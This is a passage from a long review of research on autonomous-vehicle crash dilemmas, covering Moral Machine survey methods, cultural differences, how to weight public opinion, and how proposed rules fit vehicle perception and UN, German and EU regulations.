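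The two methods still disagree about age. Paulo and colleagues suggest that players may have left the sliders near their earlier choices because they didn't want to contradict themselves. The starting positions would have strengthened this effect, since a player who had just saved several children found the slider already set towards the young. Awad and colleagues anticipated part of this worry, so they separately analysed only the sliders that players had moved and got similar results. But a player can move a slider and still leave it close to where it started. A better test would start each slider in the middle, or show the sliders to people who hadn't yet played.

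### What people choose when the survey names a rule

Bigman later worked with two of his commentators on a survey that replaces "equality" with specific instructions. In this 2025 study, Paulo and colleagues argue that people mainly want impartiality, which needs a further rule before it can guide a vehicle. They cite experiments by De Freitas and Cikara in which people were less outraged by vehicles that killed at random than by vehicles that deliberately killed members of a particular group. They think people may not find random choice attractive in itself but may accept it because it keeps personal features out of the decision.

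To test this, they gave 102 participants three dilemmas in which the vehicle had to run over a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, or a man or a woman. Each dilemma had three versions, each with a different definite rule as the impartial option: staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between the two kinds of victim.

| | Share choosing the impartial option |
|---|---|
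| Rule: stay on course | 76.1% |
| Rule: choose at random | 67.0% |
| Rule: alternate | 61.1% |
| Dilemma: sex | 89.5% |
| Dilemma: social status | 73.5% |
| Dilemma: age | 41.2% |

The rule a car uses to treat people equally makes a difference, so a survey that offers only "equality" leaves out something people care about. Researchers have not always separated equality from the rule. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) includes an option to "treat equally" but explains it as randomisation, so someone who wants an impartial car that stays on course may have no suitable answer. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) offers a random option as well as swerving and staying on course.

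More surprisingly, support for ignoring age fell from 77.3% when the option was to treat lives equally to 61.1% when it mentioned killing and 41.2% when it named a rule. In the last case, 58.8% preferred to save the young. With only 102 participants, that figure could easily be off by nearly ten points, so it doesn't establish a majority for the young. But it weakens the claim that most people want vehicles to ignore age, which Paulo and Kirchmair relied on in their main example.

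CREP's screening stage discards judgements that change with irrelevant details of wording, but it is debatable whether the difference between "treat equally" and "stay on course" is irrelevant. If the two phrases describe the same policy, people's answers should not differ. But people may need the more specific wording to realise that impartiality will sometimes mean running over a child whom the car could have saved. In that case, the 41.2% is the better-informed answer. Researchers could test this with a larger survey that explains the consequences to everyone before asking the question.

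Even a named rule can have consequences that participants didn't consider. Paulo and colleagues imagine a car about to hit a mother and her child. The car can save one of them by swerving left or right. Staying on course would be impartial, but it would kill both. A sensible policy would first rule out the unnecessary death, then choose between swerving left and right without regard to age. The 2025 survey tested only cases of one person against another, so the popularity of staying on course doesn't show that people would accept it here.

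Surveys with fixed options may also miss solutions that nobody thought to include. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compares people's answers to moral dilemmas when they have two options and when they also have a compromise and a response that reframes the problem. A crash may leave no time for a compromise, but a survey about the policy could let people delegate the question to experts. Paulo and colleagues think some people would prefer that option.

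### Who answered

The Moral Machine's volunteers were mostly young men. Its defenders reply that no recorded characteristic reversed any preference, but a characteristic can still change how strong a preference is. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (2019), women were significantly less likely than men to sacrifice a pedestrian for a passenger in four of six online experiments, and older participants were less likely than younger ones in five. A sample of mostly young men may therefore understate the public's preference for sparing pedestrians, which was only slight in the Moral Machine.

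Statisticians can correct for known imbalances. Suppose that 70% of players are men, and that 50% of the men and 60% of the women would spare the pedestrian. The raw result is 53%, and giving men and women equal weight raises it to 55%. The correction works only if the women who played resemble the women who didn't.

Bigman and Gray's experiments are a better defence of the Moral Machine's sample. Their participants were much closer to the general population of two countries, yet their forced choices leaned the same way as the players'. When other participants from the same population could also choose to treat people equally, the results were very different. For Britain and the United States, at least, the form of the question seems to have distorted the Moral Machine's findings more than the makeup of its sample did. The match with the population was still imperfect, because Bigman and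 Gray's participants belonged to an online panel and answered surveys for money, and the researchers excluded more than a fifth of them for inattention.

### Wording, order and strange cases

Moral judgements can change with the order in which people see cases, even among philosophers. Randomising the order helps because order effects then push different participants in opposite directions. Paulo and colleagues randomised the order of the dilemmas and answers in their 2025 survey. But each participant saw all nine versions, along with a warning that similar-looking options were not identical. Some people may have varied their answers because they thought they were expected to, and randomising the order does not remove that influence.

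Some changes in how a crash is presented make little difference to people's answers. In most versions, the car is heading for a pedestrian and must swerve to spare her. An experiment in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reversed this, so that the car would kill its passenger unless it swerved into the pedestrian. The reversal had no significant effect on whom participants chose to sacrifice, so their preference for sparing the pedestrian was not just a preference for swerving or for staying on course.

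A more general complaint is that crash dilemmas are too strange for anyone's reactions to be trustworthy. People learn to judge right and wrong in situations where outcomes are uncertain and context matters, and a car that will certainly kill one of two groups is unlike anything they have experienced. Some philosophers reply, as Paulo and colleagues describe in their 2024 chapter, that any single reaction to a strange case may be unreliable, but a stable difference between reactions to two similar cases needs an explanation. The trolley and footbridge cases are equally strange, so their strangeness can't explain why most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the man off the footbridge.

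This defence helps a researcher who wants to find out which features people care about. It helps a legislator less, because legislators have to know what vehicles should do in a particular kind of crash, not only that people judge two kinds of crash differently. Paulo and colleagues consider the problem unresolved and note that it affects nearly all thought experiments in ethics, including the ones philosophers use when they reject survey data.

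### Quick answers and considered ones

Harris and Etienne complained that players gave unconsidered first reactions. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* provides some evidence that people choose differently when they take longer to decide. In one of its experiments, US participants chose whether to sacrifice a single passenger or a single pedestrian, with either five or thirty seconds to decide. Those who answered quickly sacrificed the pedestrian in 21.5% of cases, and those who took longer did so in 36.5%. Three more experiments in the series found an effect in the same direction.

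The perspective participants adopted mattered less. They sacrificed the pedestrian in 22.8% of cases when they imagined being the pedestrian and in 32.4% when they imagined being the passenger, so even as passengers they usually chose to sacrifice themselves.

The survey software let people overrun the time limits, and the researchers removed about a quarter of the participants for answering too slowly in the five-second group or too quickly in the thirty-second group. The people who remained in the two groups may therefore differ in temperament as well as in how long they had to answer.

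If the effect is real, thinking for longer brought people closer to indifference between the two victims. That fits the suspicion that a forced choice hides a wish to treat people equally, since people who see no reason to favour either victim will tend to split evenly. A quick survey could then make a preference look stronger than it would be on reflection. But the majority favoured the pedestrian in both conditions, which supports using such surveys to learn the direction of a preference more than its exact strength.

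The Moral Machine's designers wanted people's calm opinions. Those are the right basis for a default crash policy, because legislators have years to think about it. But even thirty seconds alone with two pictures allows much less reflection than a citizens' jury would.

### What people say and what they do

Awad and colleagues defended hypothetical questions partly on practical grounds. When they wrote in 2020, nobody could yet observe which ethical settings people would choose when buying a vehicle, so a government that wanted to set the rules in advance could rely only on stated preferences. The 2015 surveys suggest that people's purchases would differ from those preferences.

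People's behaviour on real roads may also differ from their stated principles. UT Austin's *unyielding bias* describes research based on video footage of traffic, in which whether a person was homeless was "a very significant variable". One of the researchers concluded that people implicitly seem to value some lives less. Yet 84.7% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted vehicles to ignore social status when deciding whom to kill. A vehicle trained on such footage might learn the bias that most people say they reject.

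Behaviour doesn't always reveal people's true moral views. Someone who treats homeless people worse without noticing it may sincerely think this is wrong and welcome a vehicle that doesn't do it. Similarly, Bigman and Gray argue that a forced choice between black and white victims might reveal a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people want to share the road with racist vehicles. What people do is better evidence than what they say for predicting sales, but a carefully worded question is usually better for finding out what they think the rule should be, even if some answers reflect a wish to look good.

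Some evidence also suggests that stated preferences hold when more is at stake. According to Paulo and colleagues, Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) found that people preferred random outcomes both in hypothetical dilemmas and in decisions with real incentives. But no ethical experiment could offer incentives close to the stakes of a fatal crash.

Opinions may change once people live with the vehicles. Paulo and colleagues expect that when most cars drive themselves, people will forget the accidents that human drivers used to cause and judge the remaining deaths by a stricter standard. A programming rule that seemed acceptable in 2023 might no longer be acceptable in 2033. A government that based its default on a survey would therefore have to repeat the survey and decide how large a change in opinion would justify changing the rule.

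## Cultural and demographic differences, and whose judgements should count

Opinions about crashes differ between places as well as over time. In MIT Media Lab's *Self-driving car dilemmas reveal that moral choices are not universal*, Iyad Rahwan, one of the Moral Machine's creators, says the data show that "there are no universal rules". However, the countries in the Moral Machine mostly disagree about how much a feature matters, and seldom about which side it favours, so their differences may be less of an obstacle to a single worldwide default than his remark suggests.

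### The three clusters

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine average effects separately for each of the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 players. They standardised the results, so that a score of 1 on age means a preference for the young one standard deviation above the average country's. They then grouped the countries using Ward's method, which starts with each country as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the differences within clusters. Near the top of the resulting tree, three large clusters remain.

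The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, including Germany, Scandinavia and Britain. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, China, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster includes France, several places France has governed, and most of Latin America. The labels are only loosely geographic, since Czechia, Hungary and Turkey are in the Southern cluster and Vietnam is in the Western one.

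Southern countries had the strongest preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status, and Eastern countries had the weakest. Southern countries also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Western countries had the strongest preference for staying on course. The preference for sparing people who were crossing legally was about equally strong in all three clusters. According to Ng and Kasneci, Japan had the weakest preference for sparing more lives of the 117 countries on the project's website.

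No African cluster emerged, which Hölzer attributes to low participation. Only ten of Africa's 54 countries had enough players to be included in the analysis, whereas Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man all did. But the ten African countries didn't resemble one another much. South Africa and Tunisia fell in the Western cluster, Egypt in the Eastern, and Algeria and Morocco in the Southern. With more African players, the analysis might have shown variety within the continent rather than a fourth cluster.

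The clusters are not sharply separated. Awad and colleagues also cut the tree into nine groups and compared these with the nine cultural regions on a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. About 59% of countries belonged to the most common region in their group, far more than in random groupings, but many did not. A different merging method separated the groups better than Ward's on one of two standard tests when there were fewer than ten groups. Standardising also gives all nine preferences equal influence on the clusters, so the slight preference for staying on course counts as much as the preference for humans over pets.

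Estimates from the smallest samples are very noisy. If 101 players each finish one session, they make about 200 choices about age, so the margin of error on the share who spare the young is about six percentage points either way. The whole range between countries is only about ten points. Such figures are too imprecise to set a default for a small country.

### Strength and direction

The table shows roughly how far the average effects varied across the 130 countries, and what this means as a share of choices.

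| Players preferred to spare | Average effect, by country | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65% to 85% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
| The young over the elderly | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
| People of higher status | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60% to 75% |
| People crossing legally | 0.25 to 0.45 | 62.5% to 72.5% |
| The fit over the large | 0.05 to 0.25 | 52.5% to 62.5% |
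| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50% to 65% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50% to 60% |
| Whoever survives if the car stays on course | 0 to 0.09 | 50% to 54.5% |

In the first five rows, no country is close to an even split. If a vehicle has to choose between one child and one elderly person, and nothing else differs, most choices in every one of these countries favour the child. The majority choice would change only in a country whose preference ran the other way, and the few possible cases involve the weakest preferences, such as the one for sparing women.

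The standardised scores on the project's website can make differences between countries look larger than they are. A score of 0 marks the country with the weakest preference and 1 the country with the strongest. Japan scores 0.00 for sparing more lives and the United States 0.68, but on the ranges in the table, these scores correspond to saving the larger group in roughly 70% and 77% of choices. China's score of 0.10 for sparing the young likewise means that the preference there is weaker than in most countries, but still present.

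The strength of a preference matters when it conflicts with another. Suppose saving any person is worth one point, and people in country X give a child an extra 0.6 points while people in country Y give an extra 1.5. Both countries prefer saving more lives to fewer and children to the elderly. If a vehicle has to choose between one child and two elderly people, the elderly people score 2 in both countries, while the child scores 1.6 in X and 2.5 in Y. A vehicle that followed local opinion would therefore save the elderly people in X and the child in Y.

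Two countries can therefore agree on every simple choice and still want opposite outcomes in a mixed one. The Moral Machine's closely matched groups give little indication of how often this would happen. Baharav and colleagues found that the average vector matches each country's preferences on at least about 81% of comparisons, which suggests that such disagreements would be uncommon overall, but they are the cases in which a national default would make a difference.

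A country's weaker preference for sparing the young may also reflect a wish to ignore age, which people can't express in a forced choice. Bigman and Gray found that wish among Americans and Britons but surveyed nobody else, so their results can't show how common it is in Japan or China.

### What the country correlations can show

Awad and colleagues compared the national results with facts about each country. The table gives rank correlations, which measure how closely two orderings of the countries match, on a scale from −1 to 1.

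| Country measure | Moral Machine result | Correlation | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Stronger preference for more lives | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | Stronger preference for the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Rule of law | Stronger preference for people crossing legally | 0.30 | 122 |
| Income per person | Stronger preference for people crossing legally | 0.34 | 110 |
| Economic inequality | Stronger preference for people of higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
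| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Stronger preference for women | 0.29 | 104 |
| Cultural distance from the United States | Greater difference from American answers | 0.49 | 72 |

These correlations are good evidence that the national differences aren't just noise. If players had clicked at random, their answers wouldn't correlate with income or with answers to an unrelated survey of values. Awad and colleagues use the correlations mainly for this purpose and don't claim to have found what causes the differences.

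The correlations are still modest, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variation in the countries' rankings. Cultural and geographic distance together explained about 18% of the variation in how much countries' answers differed from American ones. Knowing that a country is individualist or has strong courts therefore can't replace asking its people for their judgements.

The possible explanations are also hard to separate, because rich countries tend to be individualist and to have strong institutions. The individualism index rests largely on questionnaires that IBM employees filled in. A correlation between countries doesn't show how individuals within them think. Awad and colleagues consider two reasons why unequal countries might favour people of higher status. Inequality may shape everyone's morals, or the rich may make up more of the players there. If the second is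 right, a national default based on these data would let wealthy early buyers set a rule that protects them at other people's expense.

The reasons for differences between countries matter for policy. Players in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, presumably because they see rules broken more often and punished less. People who cross against the signal may also have less choice in a city with few working crossings. Two countries could then share the principle that a vehicle should not penalise people who had no safe alternative, and still have good reason to adopt different rules about jaywalking. But if a country's players favour executives because they have grown used to inequality, that explains the preference without giving anyone a reason to follow it.

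### Differences between individuals

Awad and colleagues also analysed the responses of 492,921 players who gave their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion. They describe the effects of these characteristics, "all below 0.1", as too small to matter much. In their two most notable examples, men were "0.06%" less inclined to spare women, and players one standard deviation more religious than others were "0.09%" more inclined to spare humans.

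The percentage signs are almost certainly a mistake. The analysis scores each choice as 0 or 1, so a coefficient of 0.06 means six percentage points, a hundred times the printed figure. Effects smaller than a tenth of a percentage point would also hardly be worth singling out.

The six-point gap between men and women is large relative to the overall preference for sparing women, which players did in 56% of choices. If 70% of the players were men, that figure is consistent with about 54% among men and 60% among women. Measured from an even split, the women's preference would then be more than twice as strong as the men's. Religiosity has a larger effect. Players one standard deviation above the average in religiosity would spare humans in about 88% of choices, compared with about 70% for those one standard deviation below it. That gap is nearly as wide as the gap between the most different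 countries, although part of it may reflect differences between religious and secular countries.

Since no characteristic of the players reversed a preference, Awad and colleagues conclude that policymakers don't need this information. That is right for simple choices between otherwise similar groups, but where preferences conflict, differences in their strength can decide the case, within a country as well as between countries. A national average may therefore fit a country's religious and secular citizens about as badly as a world average fits two nations. The researchers also divided players by only one characteristic at a time, so some combination, such as young secular men, might have no preference for sparing women.

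### Later studies in several countries

Many later analyses of cultural differences reuse the Moral Machine's answers, so they can't confirm the clusters independently. Research with new participants supports the broad picture that people in different countries tend to have the same preferences but hold them more or less strongly. About 70,000 answers from 42 countries to three versions of the trolley problem followed the same qualitative pattern in every country, though the strength of preferences varied considerably. In experiments across 45 countries, participants in all three of the Moral Machine's clusters judged a killing more harshly when it required physical force. Individualism had no strong link to their judgements, which is a reason for caution about the Moral Machine's correlations with individualism. However, the trolley cases are about a person's action and don't vary the victims'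 age or status.

Recent evidence suggests that cultural differences shrink when the question is how vehicles should distribute risk among road users. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, put this question to almost 11,000 people in eight countries and found "strikingly similar" preferences across cultural zones. In every country, the vast majority did not simply make accidents as unlikely as possible.

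This counts against the assumption that culture divides people equally on every question about automated vehicles. It may be easier to reach a global agreement on how vehicles should drive than on whom they should spare. The clusters aren't refuted, though, because Krügel and Uhl didn't ask whether a vehicle should kill a child or a pensioner, and eight countries are too few to reproduce a map of 130 countries.

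### Whose judgements count, and for how much

Averaging the world's judgements requires deciding whose to include and how much weight to give each. Baum (2017), in *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence*, argues that a society has no single collective view, because the result depends on prior decisions about who has standing to take part, how to measure their views, and how to combine them. A vote can't settle these decisions, because someone first has to decide who votes on them. In the United States, for example, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

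Baum gives the example of a vehicle that learns how fast to drive from its occupants. Only the occupants have standing, though everyone else has to live with the pollution. In the Moral Machine, anyone who found the website had standing. Most players were in their twenties and thirties, so few answers came from children or the elderly, the two groups that the age questions compare. An official national vote would include the elderly but would normally still exclude children, and Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's population is under 15.

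The experiment also counted choices, not people, so someone who played ten sessions had ten times the influence of someone who played one. Baum calls this "vote early and often". It did little harm here, since the results were similar when Awad and colleagues used only each player's first complete session, but it could do much more harm if people knew their answers would set a policy.

Awad and colleagues describe three ways to weight countries in a world average: by the number of people who happened to play, equally, or by population. They consider each both justifiable and open to criticism. A fourth possibility is to weight people by their exposure to the risk. To see how much the choice can matter, suppose the world consists of X, Y and a third country, Z.

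| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra points for a child | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Population | 100 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Players | 10,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| Share of automated traffic | 20% | 60% | 20% |

A vehicle again has to choose between one child and two elderly people, and it saves the child if the average bonus for a child is more than 1.

| Weighting | Average bonus | The vehicle saves |
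|---|---|---|
| By number of players | 1.20 | The child |
| Every country equally | 0.97 | The two elderly people |
| By population | 0.69 | The two elderly people |
| By share of automated traffic | 1.18 | The child |

Nobody's opinion changes between the rows. Splitting Y into two countries would also change the result, even if everyone there kept the same views. The average with equal weight per country would rise to 1.10, and the vehicle would save the child. Baum compares this problem to the drawing of electoral districts. It could plausibly arise, because the Moral Machine's list of 130 countries counts Martinique, Réunion, New Caledonia and French Polynesia separately from France, so equal weights would give French citizens five votes between them and Indians one.

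Weighting countries by population treats people equally but lets a few large countries dominate. Giving every country equal weight protects small countries, as the US Senate protects small states by giving every state two senators, but it makes a Luxembourger's opinion count for far more than an Indian's. Weighting countries by their number of players has no moral argument behind it, although the published worldwide averages use this method.

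Weighting by exposure has a stronger justification, since a person who walks beside automated traffic every day has more to lose than someone who will never meet it. But exposure depends partly on the rule. A default that protected passengers would put pedestrians at greater risk and so entitle them to more influence over it. Democracies also don't usually give people extra votes because a law affects them more. Exposure is more convincing as a test of who should have any say, and it suggests that the people who use a country's roads should set the rule for them.

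Baum concludes that designers can't avoid making ethical decisions by handing them to the public, and that choosing between social choice and a fixed ethical view often matters less than deciding whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. The example supports the first point. Consulting the public can still be useful. A legislature can make these decisions openly and let people challenge them, which is better than letting them depend on who happened to visit a website.

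### One default, many defaults or a common core

A world default would treat everyone alike, wherever the crash happened, and manufacturers would need to build only one version. But there is no world legislature to choose the weights or be accountable for the result. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a 2025 survey of research and regulation, reports that there is no global approach to regulating AI and that none is likely soon, because the main economic regions differ too much. Awad and colleagues say that even a universally correct rule would work only if local people saw it as legitimate.

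With a **default for each country**, it is easier to justify whose judgements count, because countries already have electorates and parliaments. But local rules can entrench local injustices. Players in unequal countries showed a stronger preference for sparing people of higher status, and a default that followed this preference would put homeless people there at greater risk. National defaults also do nothing for minorities within a country.

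Hölzer asks whether different moral judgements would require country-specific versions of a vehicle. In software, this could be as simple as a setting that changes at the border, but it is harder to decide which country's rule should apply. France is in the Southern cluster and Germany in the Western one. If France gave priority to children and Germany ignored age, a car making the short drive from Strasbourg to Kehl would move between countries with different rules within minutes.

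It makes more sense for a car to follow the crash rule of the place where it is driving, as human drivers do with speed limits, than the rule of the country where it is registered. If cars kept the rule of their home country, French and German cars on the same street in Kehl, a German town on the French border, would treat the same German pedestrian differently, and neither she nor her parliament could change the French rule. Under the local rule, most of the people a car endangers could vote on the rule it follows, though tourists and the car's own foreign passengers could not. A child's chances of survival would still depend on which side of the Rhine she was on, but countries already accept such differences in speed limits and drink-driving laws, which also affect who dies.

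With separate rules, manufacturers would have to test and certify the vehicle's behaviour under each one, which would cost more than changing a setting. Regulators also don't yet share the same basic concepts of safety. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, published in 2025, finds that UN and EU rules aim at the absence of unreasonable risk, while a German regulation sometimes seems to require the absence of any risk. So two countries could adopt the same wording about protecting people and still approve different vehicles.

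Under the compromise, all countries would adopt a common core of a few shared principles, and each would settle the remaining questions itself. Awad and colleagues, whose three building blocks look like a natural core, take the relative agreement across broad regions as a sign that a shared machine ethics isn't hopeless.

### Whether a common core is too thin

A core that contains only what every country accepts would not necessarily be a lowest-common-denominator rule. If the test is whether every country's players leaned the same way, the core would be substantial, including the preferences for sparing humans, more lives, the young, people crossing legally and people of higher status. The preference for higher status shows that agreement among 130 countries doesn't keep a bad principle out. Someone would have to remove it on other grounds, such as human rights or the screening that CREP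 proposes.

Removing contested preferences again leaves little in the core. Germany's ethics commission would reject any priority for the young, and the preference for sparing people who are crossing legally belongs among the additions if it should vary with local conditions. That leaves the preferences for sparing people over animals and more lives over fewer, perhaps with a ban on choosing victims by status or ethnicity. These rules aren't enough to settle the case of the car with failed brakes.

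This is less of a defect in a core than in a complete default, because each country can fill the gap. France might add a rule that favours the young, and Germany might add one that keeps the car on course. The core would still protect a traveller in any country from being sacrificed for her ethnicity or poverty.

But the countries would also have to agree on which takes priority when the core and the local additions conflict. If saving more lives always comes first, local preferences only break ties. Country Y then has to let the child die to save two elderly people, although its people would choose the opposite. If Y may let its preference for children outweigh the number of lives, it can save the child, but saving more lives is no longer a common rule. "More lives are better" and "children matter more" are both widely shared, but countries can accept both without agreeing on which should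 give way. A core that contains only such shared preferences therefore leaves these conflicts unresolved, and resolving them means imposing a ranking on some countries that would have chosen a different one.

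## Whether the agreed rule can guide a real vehicle

Paulo and Kirchmair's 2025 book proposes six rules that resemble such a core. A vehicle should reduce risk, put humans first, ignore personal characteristics, save the greater number, respect traffic rules, and limit active interference and deliberate killing as far as possible. They call risk reduction "the overarching principle" but don't rank the other five. They add that regulation "needs to talk to code", because machines need more precise instructions than human drivers do. Hölzer agrees with this but objects that they hardly discuss how engineers could turn the rules into such instructions.

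Most of the rules depend on information that a vehicle may not have.

| Rule | What the vehicle needs to know | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce risk | How likely and how severe the harm from each manoeuvre would be | The estimates are rough, and there is no agreed scale for comparing injuries |
| Put humans first | Which objects are people | Sensors miss some people and report some objects that don't exist |
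| Ignore personal characteristics | Nothing about the victims | The sensors may still detect some people later than others |
| Save the greater number | How many people are in each possible path | Some are hidden, including passengers in other cars |
| Respect traffic rules | Its lane, the signals and who has right of way | The rule doesn't settle what to do when someone else breaks the law |
| Limit active interference | What would happen if it did not intervene | On a bend, even staying in lane requires steering |

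### What a vehicle can detect

The ban on considering personal characteristics is the easiest rule to follow. Hölzer wrote in December 2025 that current systems can't reliably detect age, sex or social status. A legislature that wanted vehicles to favour the young, as Moral Machine players did, could not yet put that preference into practice.

Counting people is also unreliable, since one pedestrian can be hidden behind another or behind a parked van. In a 2015 post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith asked how a vehicle could know the number or condition of the passengers in a neighbouring car. An empty automated car may look the same from the front as one with a family in the back, so applying a rule to save the greater number would sometimes require guessing.

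A car that ignores age may still treat children worse. Hölzer traces unequal treatment to three technical sources. Children are smaller, so they are harder for sensors to detect. The training data may include too few examples of some groups. Engineers may also check only the average detection rate, which can hide poor results for people of a particular size or skin tone.

Small differences in detection can have serious effects. A car travelling at 50 km/h that slows by 8 metres per second every second needs about 12 metres to stop. If it starts braking 13 metres from an adult but only 10 metres from a child, it stops before reaching the adult but hits the child at about 21 km/h.

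To reduce this gap, engineers have to label children as children in the training data. The car's perception system must therefore take age into account, even though its crash policy must ignore it. Some of the gap will remain, and Hölzer thinks policymakers should decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable.

Some vehicles may have no obvious place for a crash rule. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* discusses end-to-end driving models, which are trained mainly to copy human driving. An engineer can't make such a model ignore social status by adding a line of code. She would have to change its training or add a separate system that can override it, and then test how the car behaves.

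### Comparing probabilities

A vehicle can only estimate who will die, whereas Moral Machine players are told. The natural way to apply the first rule is therefore to compare expected harm. To calculate it, we multiply the harm in each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car. If the car brakes in its lane, it has a 20% chance of killing her. If it swerves onto the grass beside the road, it will miss her but has a 10% chance of rolling over and killing its passenger. On these central estimates, swerving is better. But a hedge hides part of the grass, and there is a one-in-five chance that a cyclist is resting behind it. If he is there, swerving also has a 60% chance of killing him.

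| Situation | Probability | Expected deaths if the car brakes | Expected deaths if it swerves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is behind the hedge | 80% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A cyclist is behind the hedge | 20% | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Overall | | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Braking is slightly better once the hidden cyclist is counted. The two options are equal when there is a one-in-six chance that he is there. The car should swerve at 15% and brake at 20%, so it would need to estimate this chance to within a few percentage points without being able to detect him.

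Uncertainty doesn't always favour braking. If the chance of rolling over were equally likely to be 5% or 15%, the average would still be 10%, so the comparison wouldn't change. The cyclist matters because he can only make swerving worse. If five pedestrians had stepped out, each with a 20% chance of being killed, braking would cause one expected death and swerving would still cause 0.22. The argument from uncertainty is therefore strongest when the two options have similar expected deaths.

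The example also counts only deaths. Hölzer points out that regulators must decide how to weigh injuries of different severity and how much a mere probability of harm should matter morally. Paulo and Kirchmair set aside situations in which a death is very unlikely, because they don't regard them as dilemmas. But a vehicle still has to choose a manoeuvre in those situations, and they are probably much more common.

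### Hölzer's argument for braking

Hölzer concludes that automated vehicles should brake by default in a crash rather than swerve, until engineers can manage these uncertainties. Other road users, including some that the car's sensors haven't detected, may react unpredictably when it swerves. Leaving the road adds uneven surfaces, obstacles and the risk of rolling over. Smith had suggested something similar ten years earlier, proposing in his post that vehicles weigh general rules such as slowing down, avoiding humans and staying in lane.

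Hölzer argues that braking also fits Paulo and Kirchmair's own rules, because it reduces risk by avoiding new dangers, limits active interference and respects traffic rules. On traffic rules, he expects most real dilemmas to begin with someone's unlawful behaviour, and thinks it questionable to weigh the lives of people who obeyed the law against the lives of those who caused the danger. He says that Moral Machine players' preference for sparing people who cross legally was as prominent as their preference for sparing the young. This is an overstatement, since the average effect was 0.35 for crossing legally and 0.49 for being young. His argument about unlawful behaviour also doesn't cover dangers that nobody caused, such as a falling rock.

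He adds that Thomson later abandoned her view that a bystander may divert the trolley towards one person to save five. If she was right to change her mind, there is less reason to let a vehicle swerve into one person to save five. But a bystander who does nothing hasn't killed anyone, whereas a car that keeps going hits the people in front of it. The car is more like Foot's tram driver, who should do the least injury he can.

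Hölzer discloses his job at Mercedes-Benz, but says he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate and that the views are his own. A manufacturer has reason to prefer a braking default because it is easier to build, test and defend in court than a system that compares victims. His argument still deserves an answer on its merits. The rule also doesn't always serve a manufacturer's customers, since a car that only brakes may kill its own passenger if a rock falls onto the road.

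Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, object that braking alone "is in itself a policy" and needs a moral defence like any other. They ask whether it would be right for a car to hit a child in the road instead of swerving into a wall. If the passenger would probably survive the impact, an absolute ban on swerving is hard to defend. A braking default therefore needs exceptions, which existing regulations partly provide.

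### What the regulations require

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car but require a person to be ready to take over. A request to take over a moment before a collision would be useless, so the system still has to choose the manoeuvre. According to Hölzer, the regulation allows it to swerve under three conditions:

1. Swerving is at least as safe for the vehicle's occupants and other road users as braking.
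2. It doesn't cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path.
3. It doesn't force a vehicle in the target lane to brake unmanageably hard.

The second condition rules out swerving into one person to save five, although most people in the surveys wanted vehicles to save the larger group. The first condition is ambiguous. If swerving has to be at least as safe for the occupants considered separately, a car may not hit the wall to save the child when that puts its passenger in more danger. If only the total risk matters, the car may hit the wall. A British proposal of May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would change other parts of the regulation, for example by requiring manufacturers to report critical incidents.

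Germany's 2021 statute covers vehicles that need no human driver in the conditions they are designed for. Their accident-avoidance systems must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the systems must give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, they may not weigh people by personal characteristics. These requirements don't mention swerving or settle whether five lives outweigh one.

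Hölzer thinks the statute and Regulation 157 have the same practical effect, because a swerve counts as reducing harm only if its results are sufficiently foreseeable. That is plausible for present vehicles. But if a car could reliably predict that swerving would kill one person instead of five, the statute would seem to allow the swerve, while Regulation 157 would not.

EU law has similar rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* requires fully automated vehicles to brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and to minimise the risk to everyone involved. When a risk to human life is unavoidable, it bans weighing people by personal characteristics. It also forbids putting the protection of people inside the vehicle above that of people outside it. That last rule would exclude the passenger-protecting car that many participants in the 2015 surveys wanted to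 buy.

The EU regulation adds that vehicles should take account of road users' vulnerability. This presumably means giving a cyclist more protection than someone in a lorry. But a frail pedestrian of 85 is also more vulnerable than a healthy one of 30, and it is unclear whether considering her frailty would count as weighing a personal characteristic.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left these clauses unchanged. It made possible the large-scale approval of automated valet parking, where cars park themselves at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users and obstacles in their path. Other fully automated vehicles remained limited to 1,500 registrations per type a year in the EU. The legislators could avoid the question of whom to spare in parking by keeping cars slow enough to stop.

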